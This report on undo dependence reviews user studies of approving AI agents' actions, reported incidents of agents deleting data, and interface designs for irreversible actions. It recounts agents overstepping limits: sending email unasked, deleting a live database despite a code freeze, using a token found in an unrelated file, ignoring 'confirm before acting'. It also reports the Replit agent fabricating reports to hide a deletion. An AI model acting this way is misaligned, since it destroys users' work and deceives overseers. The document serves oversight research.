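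High stakes alone did not have this effect. Pochampally and colleagues considered the assignment check the highest-stakes task, because an error could lead a student to hand in the wrong version, yet it had the lowest rating for wanting to be asked. They also labelled this task irreversible, but OpenClaw only identified the file, which the student would still have had to submit. The email was the only task in which the agent itself took an irreversible action.

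These results count against the idea that long experience with undo makes people overlook irreversibility in general. The students had presumably used undo for years, but they treated sending an email very differently from planning a schedule.

Irreversibility may not have been the reason, though. The email went to another person, and a student might want to see a message to her professor before it goes out even if she could recall it. The action was also arguably compensable, since a second email could correct many mistakes in a request for clarification. And the students rated the email the least successful result, which may explain some of the lower trust. Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks differed in several ways and every student did them in the same order.

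OpenClaw sent the email without showing it to the student, who then rated how much she wanted the agent to ask first. Some of the 4.65 rating is probably due to surprise. Since OpenClaw never asked for approval, the study can't show whether the students would have read the email carefully before allowing it.

The students rated their wish to check the result highest for the email, but these ratings did not differ significantly between tasks, and neither did their ratings of how much supervision the agent needed. With only 20 students, the study could easily have missed a modest difference. Still, the evidence that they wanted to be asked is much stronger than the evidence that they wanted to check the result.

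### Delegation regret

All 20 students wrote that OpenClaw had sent the email without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. Many also thought the email itself was adequate. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", when a person accepts that the agent did the work competently but regrets that it acted without approval.

They distinguish delegation regret from two older problems with automation: losing trust in a system because it makes a mistake, and being confused about what it did. Someone with delegation regret understands what the agent did and may have no complaint about the quality, but she objects because she didn't authorise the last step.

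People can raise this kind of objection even when an action is reversible. In the schedule task, eight students were surprised that OpenClaw had saved a file without telling them, although they could have deleted it. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) point to a similar complaint about two commercial agents, Operator and Manus. They watched 31 people use the agents and found that one of the main difficulties was that the agents acted as if users already trusted them, without first showing that they deserved it.

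One student in the OpenClaw study had told the agent to send an email once it was written, but still thought the agent should have paused for a person to review it. This is a reasonable wish, because the student hadn't seen the final text when giving the instruction. It also resembles undo dependence, in that someone who expects another chance to reconsider may give the first instruction with less care, and won't get that chance if the agent doesn't pause. People might rely on an expected approval prompt much as they rely on undo, though this is conjecture from a single comment.

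### Does a better view help people catch errors?

People may want control over an agent without wanting to watch it all the time. In interviews and trials for *When Should Users Check?* (2025), six of eight people were unsure when to check an agent's work, even though they could take over its screen at any point. One said they would rather do the task themselves if every step needed checking.

A clearer record of the agent's work might make checking easier. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and shows its steps as text and screenshots.

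In the first study, people ran three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six cases the agent had estimated the youth price because it couldn't find the real one, and only three of the six people noticed.

The second study compared summaries of finished work. People recognised 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The comparison is rough because each summary came with different tasks. But people who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable.

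For the third study, the researchers built an interface around the list of requirements and assumptions, and linked each item to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new people judged four answers with this interface and four with the original one. Half of the answers were wrong.

| Measure | Original interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when people found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
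| Average confidence when people missed an error (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People found errors faster with the new interface, but they did not find more. The reported averages imply that they missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. Accuracy rose slightly because people accepted two correct answers that had been wrongly rejected with the original interface.

The rise in confidence could matter more when an action is irreversible. If the shop owner misses an error, she may still wait before letting the agent send an email if she feels unsure, but she has little reason to wait if she feels confident. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green check marks beside completed requirements may have added to people's confidence. The marks relied on the agent's own reports, so a requirement it wrongly reported as complete still received one.

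These differences are uncertain because there were so few participants. The tasks also involved answering questions, not approving irreversible actions. Participants could use a browser and had about five minutes for each answer, so many repeated the task themselves. Several said they wouldn't go to that much trouble in everyday life.

### Taking part while the agent works

People might catch more errors if they followed the work as it happened. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), from the University of Southern California and Microsoft, tested an Excel agent called Pista. It pauses after each important step, explains what it did and shows the formula it used. The user can ask questions or correct that step before the agent continues.

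Sixteen people, mostly graduate students, did one task with Pista and another with an ordinary agent that made all its changes at once. They found an average of 2.12 problems per session with Pista and 1.75 with the ordinary agent. They completed about the same share of the work correctly, 53% with Pista and 50% with the ordinary agent. When they explained what the agent had done, they gave an average of 4.4 relevant points for Pista and 2.9 for the ordinary agent, a statistically significant difference.

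Sabouri and colleagues conclude that people caught errors with Pista that a later review would have missed. Their evidence comes mainly from interviews. One participant said that going through the steps made them notice a formatting rule they wouldn't have thought to check. The difference in the number of problems found is weaker evidence, because the count included some that the software had flagged and the researchers reported no significance test. They also didn't report what share of all the errors people caught.

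Most people said they felt more in control with Pista, but this didn't always make them more careful. One participant trusted it more and so "didn't feel the need to be as thorough". Checking less thoroughly could be sensible if the steps really were easier to verify, but it could also let errors through.

The study also gives a reason to think undo can improve oversight. In an earlier trial of the prototype with eight people, users could correct a step but couldn't go back to the previous version. Five were reluctant to make changes because they couldn't predict the effect on later steps. Pista therefore kept the original work and put each major correction in a separate branch. Fifteen of the 16 people in the main study used this feature. The two versions differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that being able to go back made people more willing to step in. It seems plausible, though,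 because correcting an agent is less risky when a bad correction can't spoil the rest of the work.

### Plans that look right

The shop owner could instead review the plan before the agent starts. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), He, Demartini and Gadiraju tested this with 248 people and six simulated everyday tasks. Some people could edit the agent's plan, some could approve or correct each action as the agent carried it out, some could do both and some could do neither. The agent used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is far weaker than current models.

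The plans for exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill and booking a television repair were flawed. People in a pilot study had also rated these three tasks among the riskiest. The other three tasks, which included setting an alarm, had sound plans. The researchers asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce the right result.

When a task started with a sound plan, 75% to 97% of people in each group judged the plan correctly, compared with only 3% to 27% when the plan was flawed. Letting people edit the plan did not improve their judgment.

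People were less gullible than the low figures suggest. He and colleagues counted anyone who trusted an imperfect plan as wrong, but the credit card plan still produced the right result 78% of the time when the agent worked alone. The currency plan is a clearer example of misplaced trust. The user wanted two exchanges, but the plan combined them into one step, so the agent made only one. In the two groups that couldn't edit this plan, it never produced the right result, yet 89% and 80% of people trusted it.

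Editing raised the success rate for the currency task from zero to between 10% and 13%, but some people damaged correct plans. In the alarm task, the success rate was 95% when people were not involved and 75% when they could edit the plan but not the agent's later actions.

Supervising each action helped in a task about a trip to Japan, where the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. The agent got the right result at most 6% of the time without supervision and 22% or 23% of the time with it, so most people still let a wrong itinerary through.

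People who thought a task was riskier trusted the plan less and felt less confident, but they were no better at judging whether the agent had carried out the task correctly (the correlation between perceived risk and correct judgment was zero). These findings are only correlational, and the riskier tasks had worse plans. Still, general caution may not be enough, because a worried user may refuse more of an agent's proposals without getting better at telling the good ones from the bad.

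### Asking to be asked

Yan's experiment with a simulated day of errands more directly compares what people say they want with what they do. In addition to the group described earlier that approved every action, another 35 people set rules in advance for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. For each kind, they could tell the assistant to go ahead, ask first or never do it.

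The people who set rules for the assistant chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, including 29 of the 35 about deletion. When the assistant later proposed actions that went beyond the user's request, these rules produced 199 prompts. People approved 133 of them (67%), while the group that was asked to approve every action allowed 40%. The assistant asked 29 people whether it could permanently delete an old timesheet, and 17 allowed it.

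Part of the difference between the groups arose because people who had chosen "never" for deletions didn't see the timesheet prompt, so those who answered it were more permissive. But this can't explain the whole difference. Counting the actions that the rules allowed or blocked automatically, 60% of the unrequested actions went ahead in the group with rules, still well above the 40% in the other group. The two designs also differed in other ways, so the result doesn't show that setting a rule made people less careful.

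Some people approved actions they had earlier said the assistant should never take. Before the simulated day, Yan asked participants how the assistant should handle particular actions. In 56 cases, someone in the group with rules had said the assistant should never take an action but later saw a prompt for it, because they had set the general rule to "ask". They approved the action in 24 of these cases. Seventeen of the 35 people did this at least once.

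These people may have had good reasons to change their minds. An action can seem more useful in context than it did in a questionnaire, and no real money or files were at risk. The "ask" rules also worked as intended, because they left the final decision to the user. But feeling in control was a poor guide to how much protection people had. They reported similarly high levels of control under every design Yan tested, even though the group with rules blocked fewer unrequested actions.

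An approval prompt prevents an error only if it appears and the person recognises the problem. Suppose an agent asks before half of its irreversible actions, and the user catches 40% of the errors in those prompts. She stops 20% of all errors. If she asks for more control and the agent starts prompting her every time, she will stop 40%, provided she stays equally careful. But if the extra prompts make her less attentive and she catches only 20%, she will stop no more errors than before.

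If the agent had shown the email to the students in the OpenClaw study, they might have read it closely, or they might have glanced at it and approved it, as most of Anthropic's testers apparently did with a dangerous command. No known study has compared how carefully people check the same agent action when they can undo it and when they can't. Without such a study, people's strong wish to be asked before an irreversible action is good evidence that they care about such actions, but weak evidence that they will catch mistakes.

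## What did users believe about recovery when agents destroyed their data?

Real accidents could show what people rely on when their own data is at stake. In five widely reported cases from 2025 and 2026, an AI agent apparently deleted someone's work, but none of them clearly shows undo dependence. In the closest case, a company founder lost his backups along with his database, but the agent never asked him to approve the deletion, so he could not have approved it carelessly.

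A clear case would need evidence that the person believed they could recover the data, that this belief led them to check the agent less or give it more freedom, and that the recovery then failed. Accident reports usually cover the recovery and sometimes the belief. They seldom show whether the belief made anyone less careful, because people rarely write down why they didn't check something.

### Recoverable data that seemed lost

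In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building a web app with Replit's coding agent. He had worked with it for nine days, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, and the app's database held executives' contact details. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all code changes. SFist (2025) reported that the agent deleted his live database anyway, and that Lemkin said it then made up reports and user data to hide the deletion.

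In posts reproduced by the news site LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that Replit had told him its rollback feature didn't work on databases and that it had destroyed every earlier version. He later added that "Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work."

The accounts agree that the data was recovered but differ on who recovered it and how. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered it manually, while Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, writes that Lemkin ran the rollback against the agent's advice. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* quotes an article that credits Replit with the recovery.

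For a while, Lemkin underestimated what undo could do. The technology site The Stack remarked that he seemed to believe the agent's claim that rollback would not work, even though Replit's quick-start guide said that rollback covered "any database changes". The guide also said that rollback affected the "development environment", so a careful reader might still have wondered whether it covered a live database. Someone who believed the agent could spend weeks re-creating data that a rollback would have restored.

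Lemkin formed this belief after the deletion, so it can't have made him careless beforehand. His known safeguard was the freeze, an instruction the agent did not follow.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing separate databases for development and live use, improvements to rollback, and a mode in which the agent only plans. Replit now has a separate procedure for restoring a live database, so a user who remembers Lemkin's case would be wrong to expect an ordinary rollback to restore one.

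Reports also conflict on what Lemkin did next. Tom's Hardware wrote that he would not trust Replit with further projects, but SFist reported that he was still using it after what he called "mega improvements". He may have changed his mind.

### Backups that disappeared with the data

Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* is a first-hand account of a data loss at his company, PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. On April 24, 2026, an agent in the coding editor Cursor was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a test version of its systems. The agent had a problem with its login details and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It deleted the volume using an access token (a password for software) that it had found in an unrelated file. The volume held the live database, and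 the deletion took nine seconds.

The agent sent the command without asking Crane first. It used Railway's API, which lets programs give Railway instructions, and the API had no confirmation step.

Railway stored each volume's backups in the volume itself, so deleting the volume deleted them too. Such backups help when some of the data in a volume is lost, but not when the whole volume is. The newest backup Crane could still use was three months old.

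Customers who read only the beginning of Railway's help page *Backups* could easily have expected their backups to survive if a volume was wiped. The page begins by describing "data recovery for all content stored in volumes". Crane quotes a warning from Railway's documentation that "wiping a volume deletes all backups", but complains that it was buried.

Crane implies that this surprised him, but he doesn't say that he supervised the agent less because he had backups. The mistaken belief he describes most clearly is that he underestimated what the agent could access, rather than that he overestimated what he could restore. He had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it could also delete volumes. He writes that he would never have stored it if he had known.

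For at least a day, he also seems to have underestimated how much data he could restore. He went back to the three-month-old backup and began helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the missing data. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* reports that both sides confirmed the recovery.

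The recovery came too late to prevent some of the harm. On the Saturday morning after the deletion, customers arrived to collect rental cars and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Recovering the database did not reverse this, and the companies could only apologise to the customers or compensate them.

In September 2026, a developer reportedly lost both a project and its version history. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, which draws on a Reddit post that has since disappeared, reports that Claude Code deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that the developer had told the agent to modify only a test copy of the project. But a directory junction, a Windows link that makes a folder appear in a second place, led the agent to treat the original files as part of the copy.

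The agent also wiped the project's local Git history, normally an obvious way to restore the files. Cross doesn't report whether the developer had another copy of that history or got the files back, and notes that nobody has independently verified the story.

If the story is true, the developer had been fairly careful. They had made a test copy, which should have protected the original whether or not undo worked. An approval prompt might not have helped either, because it could have shown a folder that appeared to be inside the copy.

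### The same deletion, with and without undo

Before the PocketOS accident, whether a Railway customer could undo a deletion depended on how they made it, according to Railway's explanation quoted in Tom's Hardware. Customers who deleted a volume through the dashboard, Railway's control panel for people, had 48 hours to undo it. If a program sent the same command through the API, the deletion took effect immediately, "with no way to undo it".

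This difference matters because people often work through a dashboard, while an agent can go straight to the API. A customer who deletes a volume by hand and restores it the next day might reasonably conclude that Railway lets her undo any such deletion, including one her agent makes through the API. Her mistake would be a false belief rather than a careless habit.

There is no sign that Crane reasoned this way, but another customer had already run into the same gap. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's forum, the customer asked whether any snapshot could restore a volume that had disappeared on April 13, 11 days before the PocketOS deletion. A Railway employee replied that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard and that the API documentation described the deletion as permanent.

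After the PocketOS accident, Railway gave API deletions the same 48-hour window. Some customers also took their own precautions. In the forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a user named sungkhum asked Railway about the problems Crane had described. Someone in the thread had read Crane's post and added another kind of backup to their project.

The rescue also gave at least one customer false hope. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had lost the contents of a live database asked Railway for the same help PocketOS had received. The reply was that the cases were very different. The PocketOS agent had deleted a whole volume, and Railway kept a snapshot in case of such deletions. The other customer's command had emptied part of a database but left the volume in place.

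The customer probably thought that in both accidents a database had been deleted and Railway could restore it. But this customer cited the PocketOS rescue only after losing the data, so the thread doesn't show that the rescue had made anyone less careful.

### Planned recovery or good luck

On November 4, 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber the pages in an old set of lecture notes. When he came back from lunch, his current syllabus and a year of notes on constitutional law were gone. Cross reports that he restored everything from Dropbox, which keeps earlier versions of files. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* says Baude shared the story as a public service announcement.

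Cross doesn't say whether Baude knew that Dropbox kept earlier versions. If he did, going to lunch may have been sensible, since watching the agent would have taken up his lunch break and restoring a few files usually takes minutes. If he had never thought about Dropbox, he was lucky, but the outcome would have been the same.

He may also have thought the task too harmless to need watching, because renumbering pages doesn't sound like something that could delete a syllabus. Someone who sees almost no risk has no reason to think about recovery, so leaving an agent unattended isn't in itself a sign of undo dependence.

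### A loss that probably involved no agent

In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of a reality series, The Challenge Sverige. Unnamed sources said the production company had given the agent access to the server that held the edit, according to a summary of the report in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026). The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a technical breakdown but said it knew nothing about an AI.

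TV4 then investigated and denied that AI was involved. It concluded that a person had deleted the edit by mistake, and its programme director said a backup had failed (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*). The raw footage survived, so the producers can edit the series again, but TV4 has had to postpone the premiere until 2027.

Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) treated the agent's role as disputed from the start. Prada's *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (2026) presented the deletion as an agent accident, although its subheading said that TV4 blamed human error and a failed backup.

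The case is poor evidence about agents because TV4's investigation was not independent and the other version rests on anonymous sources. If TV4 is right, people lost work and then found that their backup had failed, a problem that long predates AI agents.

### Was anybody asked?

Oversight can fail in at least three ways in cases like these. The agent may act without asking, the user may approve an action without understanding its consequences, or the user may rely on a recovery method that doesn't work. The table leaves out the television edit.

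| Case | Did the agent ask before deleting? | Precautions the user is known to have taken | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | No | A freeze on code changes | The database |
| PocketOS | No | Safety rules in the project's settings, and backups | The database, after more than 30 hours |
| 48,000 files | Unknown | A test copy, and an instruction to leave the original alone | Unknown |
| Lecture notes | Unknown, but the user was at lunch | Unknown | All the files |

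The Replit and PocketOS agents acted without asking. No user in the four cases is known to have read a prompt and misunderstood it, though unclear prompts contributed to the file damage in some of the reports that Zhong and colleagues analysed.

Only PocketOS comes close to the third kind of failure, because its backups were useless when Crane needed them. But it isn't known whether having backups led him to give the agent more freedom.

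A user can also rely on undo long before an accident. Suppose a programmer turns off approval prompts because she has backups, and a month later the agent deletes both her files and the backups. Undo dependence may have led her to decide that she didn't need to be asked, but a news report would probably say that the agent acted without asking. To classify her case correctly, a researcher would need to know why she changed the setting.

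In three of the four cases, users had given the agent instructions that should have prevented the damage. Lemkin had ordered a freeze, the developer had told the agent to leave the original files alone, and Crane had written safety rules into his project's settings. Crane concluded that such rules are only advice to the agent, and that companies like Railway have to enforce limits in their own systems.

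These accounts fit a simpler explanation than undo dependence: the users thought they had kept the agent away from anything valuable. People who believe this have little reason to watch the agent closely, whether or not they can undo its actions.

### Why published losses are weak evidence

People are more likely to report a disaster than a quick recovery, so published accounts can make permanent loss look far more common than it is. Suppose agents delete important files for 1,000 users, of whom 900 restore them within minutes and 100 lose them for good. If 1% of the first group and half of the second write about it, there will be 9 stories about recovery and 50 about permanent loss. Permanent loss would account for 85% of the stories although it happened to only 10% of the users, and most of the unreported cases would be ones in which relying on undo worked well.

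Some users' reports also disappear before anyone can check them. The Reddit post about the 48,000 files is gone, and so is a post Vanlightly describes, in which a user said Google's Gemini CLI agent had deleted his files.

People's explanations after a loss may be incomplete even when they are honest. Crane wrote his account about a day after the deletion, while in a dispute with Railway and after contacting lawyers, so he had good reason to stress what the companies had failed to tell him. An embarrassed user may talk about the instruction an agent ignored rather than the backup she never tested, which would make undo dependence look rarer than it is. Other users may say "I thought I had backups" to excuse carelessness that had nothing to do with backups, which would make it look more common.

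The agents' own explanations are even less reliable. Crane published what he called a confession, in which the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. The Verge, in *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"*, advised readers to be sceptical of details from the chatbot. An agent writes such a message after the event, and it may not describe what led to the action. In the Replit case, the agent was also wrong about recovery.

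There is also no comparison group. Even if four out of five people who lost data had trusted their backups, the same share of users who lost nothing might have trusted theirs. To learn whether trust in backups leads to more accidents, researchers would have to compare users who did similar work with similar agents but had different beliefs about recovery.

A message sent before the accident would be better evidence of what a user believed than an explanation given afterwards. If a user had told the agent "go ahead, everything is backed up" and then lost both the files and the backup, the message would show that she was relying on recovery before she knew the outcome. Companies that run agents may well have such messages in their logs, along with many from users who wrote the same thing and lost nothing.

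## How should an agent's interface show that an action cannot be undone?

The interface should describe what the specific action will do and who it will affect, and where possible give the user some time to cancel. A generic label such as "permanent" is the easiest option to add and probably the least effective. The best evidence comes from hospitals, where making staff re-enter a patient's details prevented more errors than making them click through an alert. No known study has tested a warning that an AI agent's action is irreversible, so applying these results to agents takes some guesswork.

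An interface can't reliably warn a person about an irreversible action unless the software withholds the action until the person answers. The Replit and PocketOS agents deleted data without asking. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting", but it started deleting messages from her inbox anyway. Her request was only an instruction to the agent, which it could fail to follow.

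The main designs guard against different mistakes:

| Design | How it works | Mistake it could prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Label or colour | The prompt has a mark, such as a red border or the word "permanent" | The user doesn't realise that the action is irreversible |
| Plain statement | The prompt describes what the user will lose or reveal | She misunderstands what the action will do |
| Typing or re-entry | She types a word, or details of the target | The action has the wrong target |
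| Forced delay | The "Allow" button doesn't work for a few seconds | She clicks too quickly |
| Draft or staging | The agent prepares the action and she carries out the last step | The finished result contains a visible error |
| Grace period | The action waits, or the software keeps a copy, for a set time | She notices the error soon afterwards |

### Labels that people stop noticing

A label helps only while people pay attention to it. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues designed a "polymorphic" security warning, which changes its appearance to slow habituation. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, they report that it held people's attention better than an ordinary warning, both in brain scans and in a separate mouse-tracking experiment. Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017) found in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* that this advantage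 lasted throughout a five-day experiment.

*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) also includes a field experiment, because paying attention to a warning in a scanner doesn't guarantee a good decision. For three weeks, 102 students downloaded and ranked three phone apps each weekday. Before each download, a warning listed what the app would be allowed to do. The researchers told the students to reject any app that could delete their photos, charge their credit card, record sound at any time or sell their browsing data. The warning always looked the same for 55 students, while its appearance kept changing for the other 47.

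The students rejected fewer of the forbidden apps as the weeks went on, but the decline was much slower with the changing warnings. *Paying Attention to Notifications* (BYU Marriott School of Business, 2018) reports that people heeded changing warnings 20 percent more of the time.

All the students had passed a quiz on which permissions to reject, so they were ignoring warnings they understood. An agent's user could likewise know that a red border means "irreversible" and still stop noticing it. Changing the border's appearance might help, but a warning that keeps changing is harder to recognise. An interface could keep the same wording and vary the layout, though this is untested for agents.

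A mark can help without interrupting anyone if it contains useful information. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* covered more than 2.5 million medical orders for 71,851 patients. When the record displayed the patient's photograph, staff placed significantly fewer orders for the wrong person and spent no extra time. *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events* (Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues, 2024) found 40% lower odds of an apparent wrong-patient order with a photograph in a children's hospital system. Neither study assigned photographs at random, so patients with and without them may have differed in other ways.

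A photograph shows whose record is open, but a red border looks the same on every irreversible action. For an agent's email, the equivalent might be the recipient's name and picture beside the "Send" button.

### Making people stop

Some designs block the risky choice until the person has had a chance to look at the important information. In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues compared security dialogs of this kind with dialogs that only highlighted the information. Their *Harder to Ignore?* describes an experiment in which people answered the same dialog many times, until they were used to it, and then the text in one field changed. Those whose dialogs had temporarily blocked them were two to three times as likely as the control group to make an informed decision. An agent's approval prompts are similar, because the box stays the same while the one detail that matters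 changes.

The largest trial took place in hospitals, where a doctor with the wrong record open can order a drug for the wrong patient. Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues randomly assigned 4,028 healthcare providers to three groups and examined 901,776 ordering sessions (*Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, 2013). One group placed orders as usual. According to Columbia University's *Our Impact*, the second group saw an alert with the patient's name, gender and age and clicked once to confirm the identity, while the third had to enter the patient's initials, gender and age before the order screen would open.

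The alert reduced the odds of an apparent wrong-patient order by 16% (95% confidence interval 2% to 28%), and re-entry reduced them by 40% (29% to 50%). Because such errors are rare, 100 errors would fall to about 84 with the alert and 60 with re-entry.

The researchers counted an apparent error when a provider cancelled an order within ten minutes and then placed it for a different patient. In an earlier check, 170 of 223 such cases were real wrong-patient orders. The measure misses every wrong order that nobody noticed, so the trial can't show whether re-entry prevented those too.

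This result counts against Aza Raskin's view that making people type something only draws their attention to the typing. But the providers typed the details they needed to check, whereas a user who types "DELETE" enters nothing about what she is deleting. A better prompt might ask the shop owner to type the customer's name before the agent sends a refund, then check it against the recipient's name.

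A confirmation prompt that asks the user to type an answer works only if she already knows the right one. A programmer whose agent wants to delete a storage volume may not know the volume's name. If the prompt asked for it, she would probably copy it from the screen.

A forced delay is simpler, because the user doesn't have to know or type anything. *Intercepting Wrong-Patient Orders* describes a dialog in five emergency departments that made staff wait 2.5 seconds before they could confirm the patient's identity. NEJM Journal Watch reports that wrong-patient orders fell by 30%, from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000. The study compared rates before and after the change, so something else may have contributed. It also can't separate the effect of the delay from the effect of being asked to confirm the patient's identity.

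The delay took up 1.5 hours of physicians' time for each error it prevented, partly because physicians usually took longer than the minimum. At that rate, delaying an agent's actions would be worthwhile only if the average error prevented would have been worse for the user than losing 90 minutes. Sending an email to the wrong person is often that harmful, while a mistake in a private draft rarely is.

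Re-entry also takes time. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) describes a later pilot in which near misses fell by 35% in eight weeks. Re-entry added 6.2 seconds to each session at first, but only 4.0 seconds for providers who knew the system better. These providers may have become more skilled or less attentive, and the times alone don't show which.

In Adelman and colleagues' trial, re-entry added 6.6 seconds. If an agent's user approves 100 actions a day, requiring re-entry for every action would take 11 minutes. If only one of those actions is irreversible, requiring it only for that action would take less than seven seconds a day, and she would get less practice at rushing through it.

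### Describing the consequence

Making people pause before approving an action helps only if they can then see what is wrong with it. The best evidence on what an agent's approval prompt should contain comes from Hossain and colleagues' experiment with four kinds of prompt. People approved 55% of forbidden proposals with the simplest prompt and 24% with the most detailed one. Approvals of legitimate proposals also fell, from 92% to 86%.

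Hossain and colleagues also tested whether how a prompt arranges the facts matters, by comparing their two fullest prompts, which contained the same facts. One listed the agent's earlier steps in order. The other connected the steps that mattered in a short statement, for example that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoices and was about to send it to the auditor.

After adjusting for differences such as the type of task, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the statement lowered the approval rate for forbidden proposals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the list. The plausible range was from a 19.7-point fall to a 3.8-point rise, so the statement may not have helped at all. When the problem depended on a chain of several steps, people approved seven of 30 forbidden proposals with each prompt.

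People also rated the workload of the fullest prompt at 43 on a 100-point scale, compared with 27 for the simplest, and took about twice as long to make each decision with it.

These drawbacks matter more when bad proposals are rare. Half of the proposals in the experiment were forbidden. If only ten in 1,000 were, and people approved the same proportions of forbidden and legitimate proposals as before, the fullest prompt would prevent about three bad approvals. But people would also refuse 58 more legitimate proposals and spend nearly five extra hours deciding. The prompt would not be worthwhile for edits to a draft, but it could be for emails that reveal customers' personal details.

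Hossain and colleagues designed their prompt around four rules, which also suit irreversible actions:

1. Show the user's original instruction word for word.
2. Show the exact action, item and recipient from the software's own records, not from the agent's description.
3. Describe the combined effect of this action and the relevant earlier ones.
4. Link each claim to its evidence, and show any gaps.

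### Rewriting a prompt

Suppose the shop owner tells her agent, "Tell our suppliers how many mugs we sold in November." The agent proposes a command, and a bare prompt appears:

> Allow this command? `mail send --to suppliers-all --attach orders_nov.csv`

To spot the problem, she would have to know who is on the mailing list and what is in the file. Adding "This action is permanent" would be accurate, but it would reveal neither. A fuller prompt could look like this:

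| Part of the prompt | Text |
|---|---|
| Effect | Email a file containing the names, addresses and phone numbers of 214 customers |
| Who will see it | 38 people at 12 supplier companies |
| What you asked for | "Tell our suppliers how many mugs we sold in November" |
| What you can restore, and until when | You can cancel for 30 seconds after you click. After that, nobody can take the file back |
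| Buttons | "Send customer details to 38 people" and "Don't send" |

The shop owner can now see that the agent is about to send far more than she asked for. The button also repeats the consequence, so she may notice it even if she skips the rest.

The software would have to count the recipients on the mailing list and read the file. If it relied on the agent's summary, the first line might read "November sales figures", and the mistake would stay hidden. If it can't open the file or determine how long the mail service will hold the message, the prompt should show "unknown" on the corresponding line.

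The same format can describe partial recovery, which is more useful than saying "You can undo this". If the agent proposes deleting a spreadsheet, the prompt might show that the owner can restore the file from the trash until January 4, but anyone using its shared link will lose access immediately.

### Drafts, copies and grace periods

Making the action reversible may be better still. The simplest way is for the agent to prepare a draft and let the user send it. Most students in the OpenClaw study wanted this kind of preview. A draft also shows the user the message as its recipient will see it, so she doesn't have to interpret a command. But she may not read the draft, and she may click "Send" as automatically as she clicks "Allow".

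A grace period lets the user change her mind after approving an action. One version delays the action, as when a mail service waits 30 seconds before sending a message. If she cancels in that time, there is nothing to undo because nobody has seen the message. The other version carries out the action but keeps a copy of what was deleted, as Railway now does for 48 hours. This protects the data, but any service that depends on it still stops working immediately.

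The hospital research suggests that people often notice their mistakes within minutes. Adelman and colleagues estimated that staff at four hospitals placed 5,246 orders for the wrong patient in 2009, counting only orders that a provider cancelled within ten minutes. A grace period could catch errors like these, but the figure doesn't show how many others went unnoticed. The providers were also correcting their own actions, whereas a user who has only approved an agent's action may know less about what it should have been.

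A grace period is a form of undo, so it could lead people to check less before they click, although Fleck and Mitroff found no measurable effect of this kind in their search experiment.

Software can also save a copy before the agent acts so that the action can be undone. Waghmare and Sufi looked at 59 recorded cases in which an agent added text to a file, and judged that only 15, about a quarter, met the conditions for a private backup. In a simulation, they restored all 15 files exactly.

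### When to interrupt

A well-designed prompt also has to appear at the right time. In *When Should Users Check?*, 48 people supervised a simulated agent that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. They always checked its work at the end, and sometimes also at points chosen by a mathematical model.

The model finds the schedule with the lowest expected time. It adds up the time the user takes to confirm the work so far, the time she takes to find and correct the first mistake if there is one, and the time the agent takes to redo the steps from there. For example, if the agent makes a mistake in step 2 of 16, it must redo 15 steps when the user checks only at the end, but only three when she checks after step 4.

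The extra checks reduced the average time per task by 13.54%, from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. They cut the time by about 29% when the agent made its mistake early and by about 2% when it made it in the middle, but added 4.5% when the mistake came late. Six of each person's seven trials contained a mistake, so the savings would be smaller with an agent that seldom makes one.

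This schedule does not suit irreversible actions, because it is based on a model that covers only time and in which the agent can redo a faulty step. If the agent has already emailed the wrong person, a check comes too late. The researchers suggest that future systems could require a check for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems. That check would have to come before the action and show the action's exact details, such as the recipient of an email.

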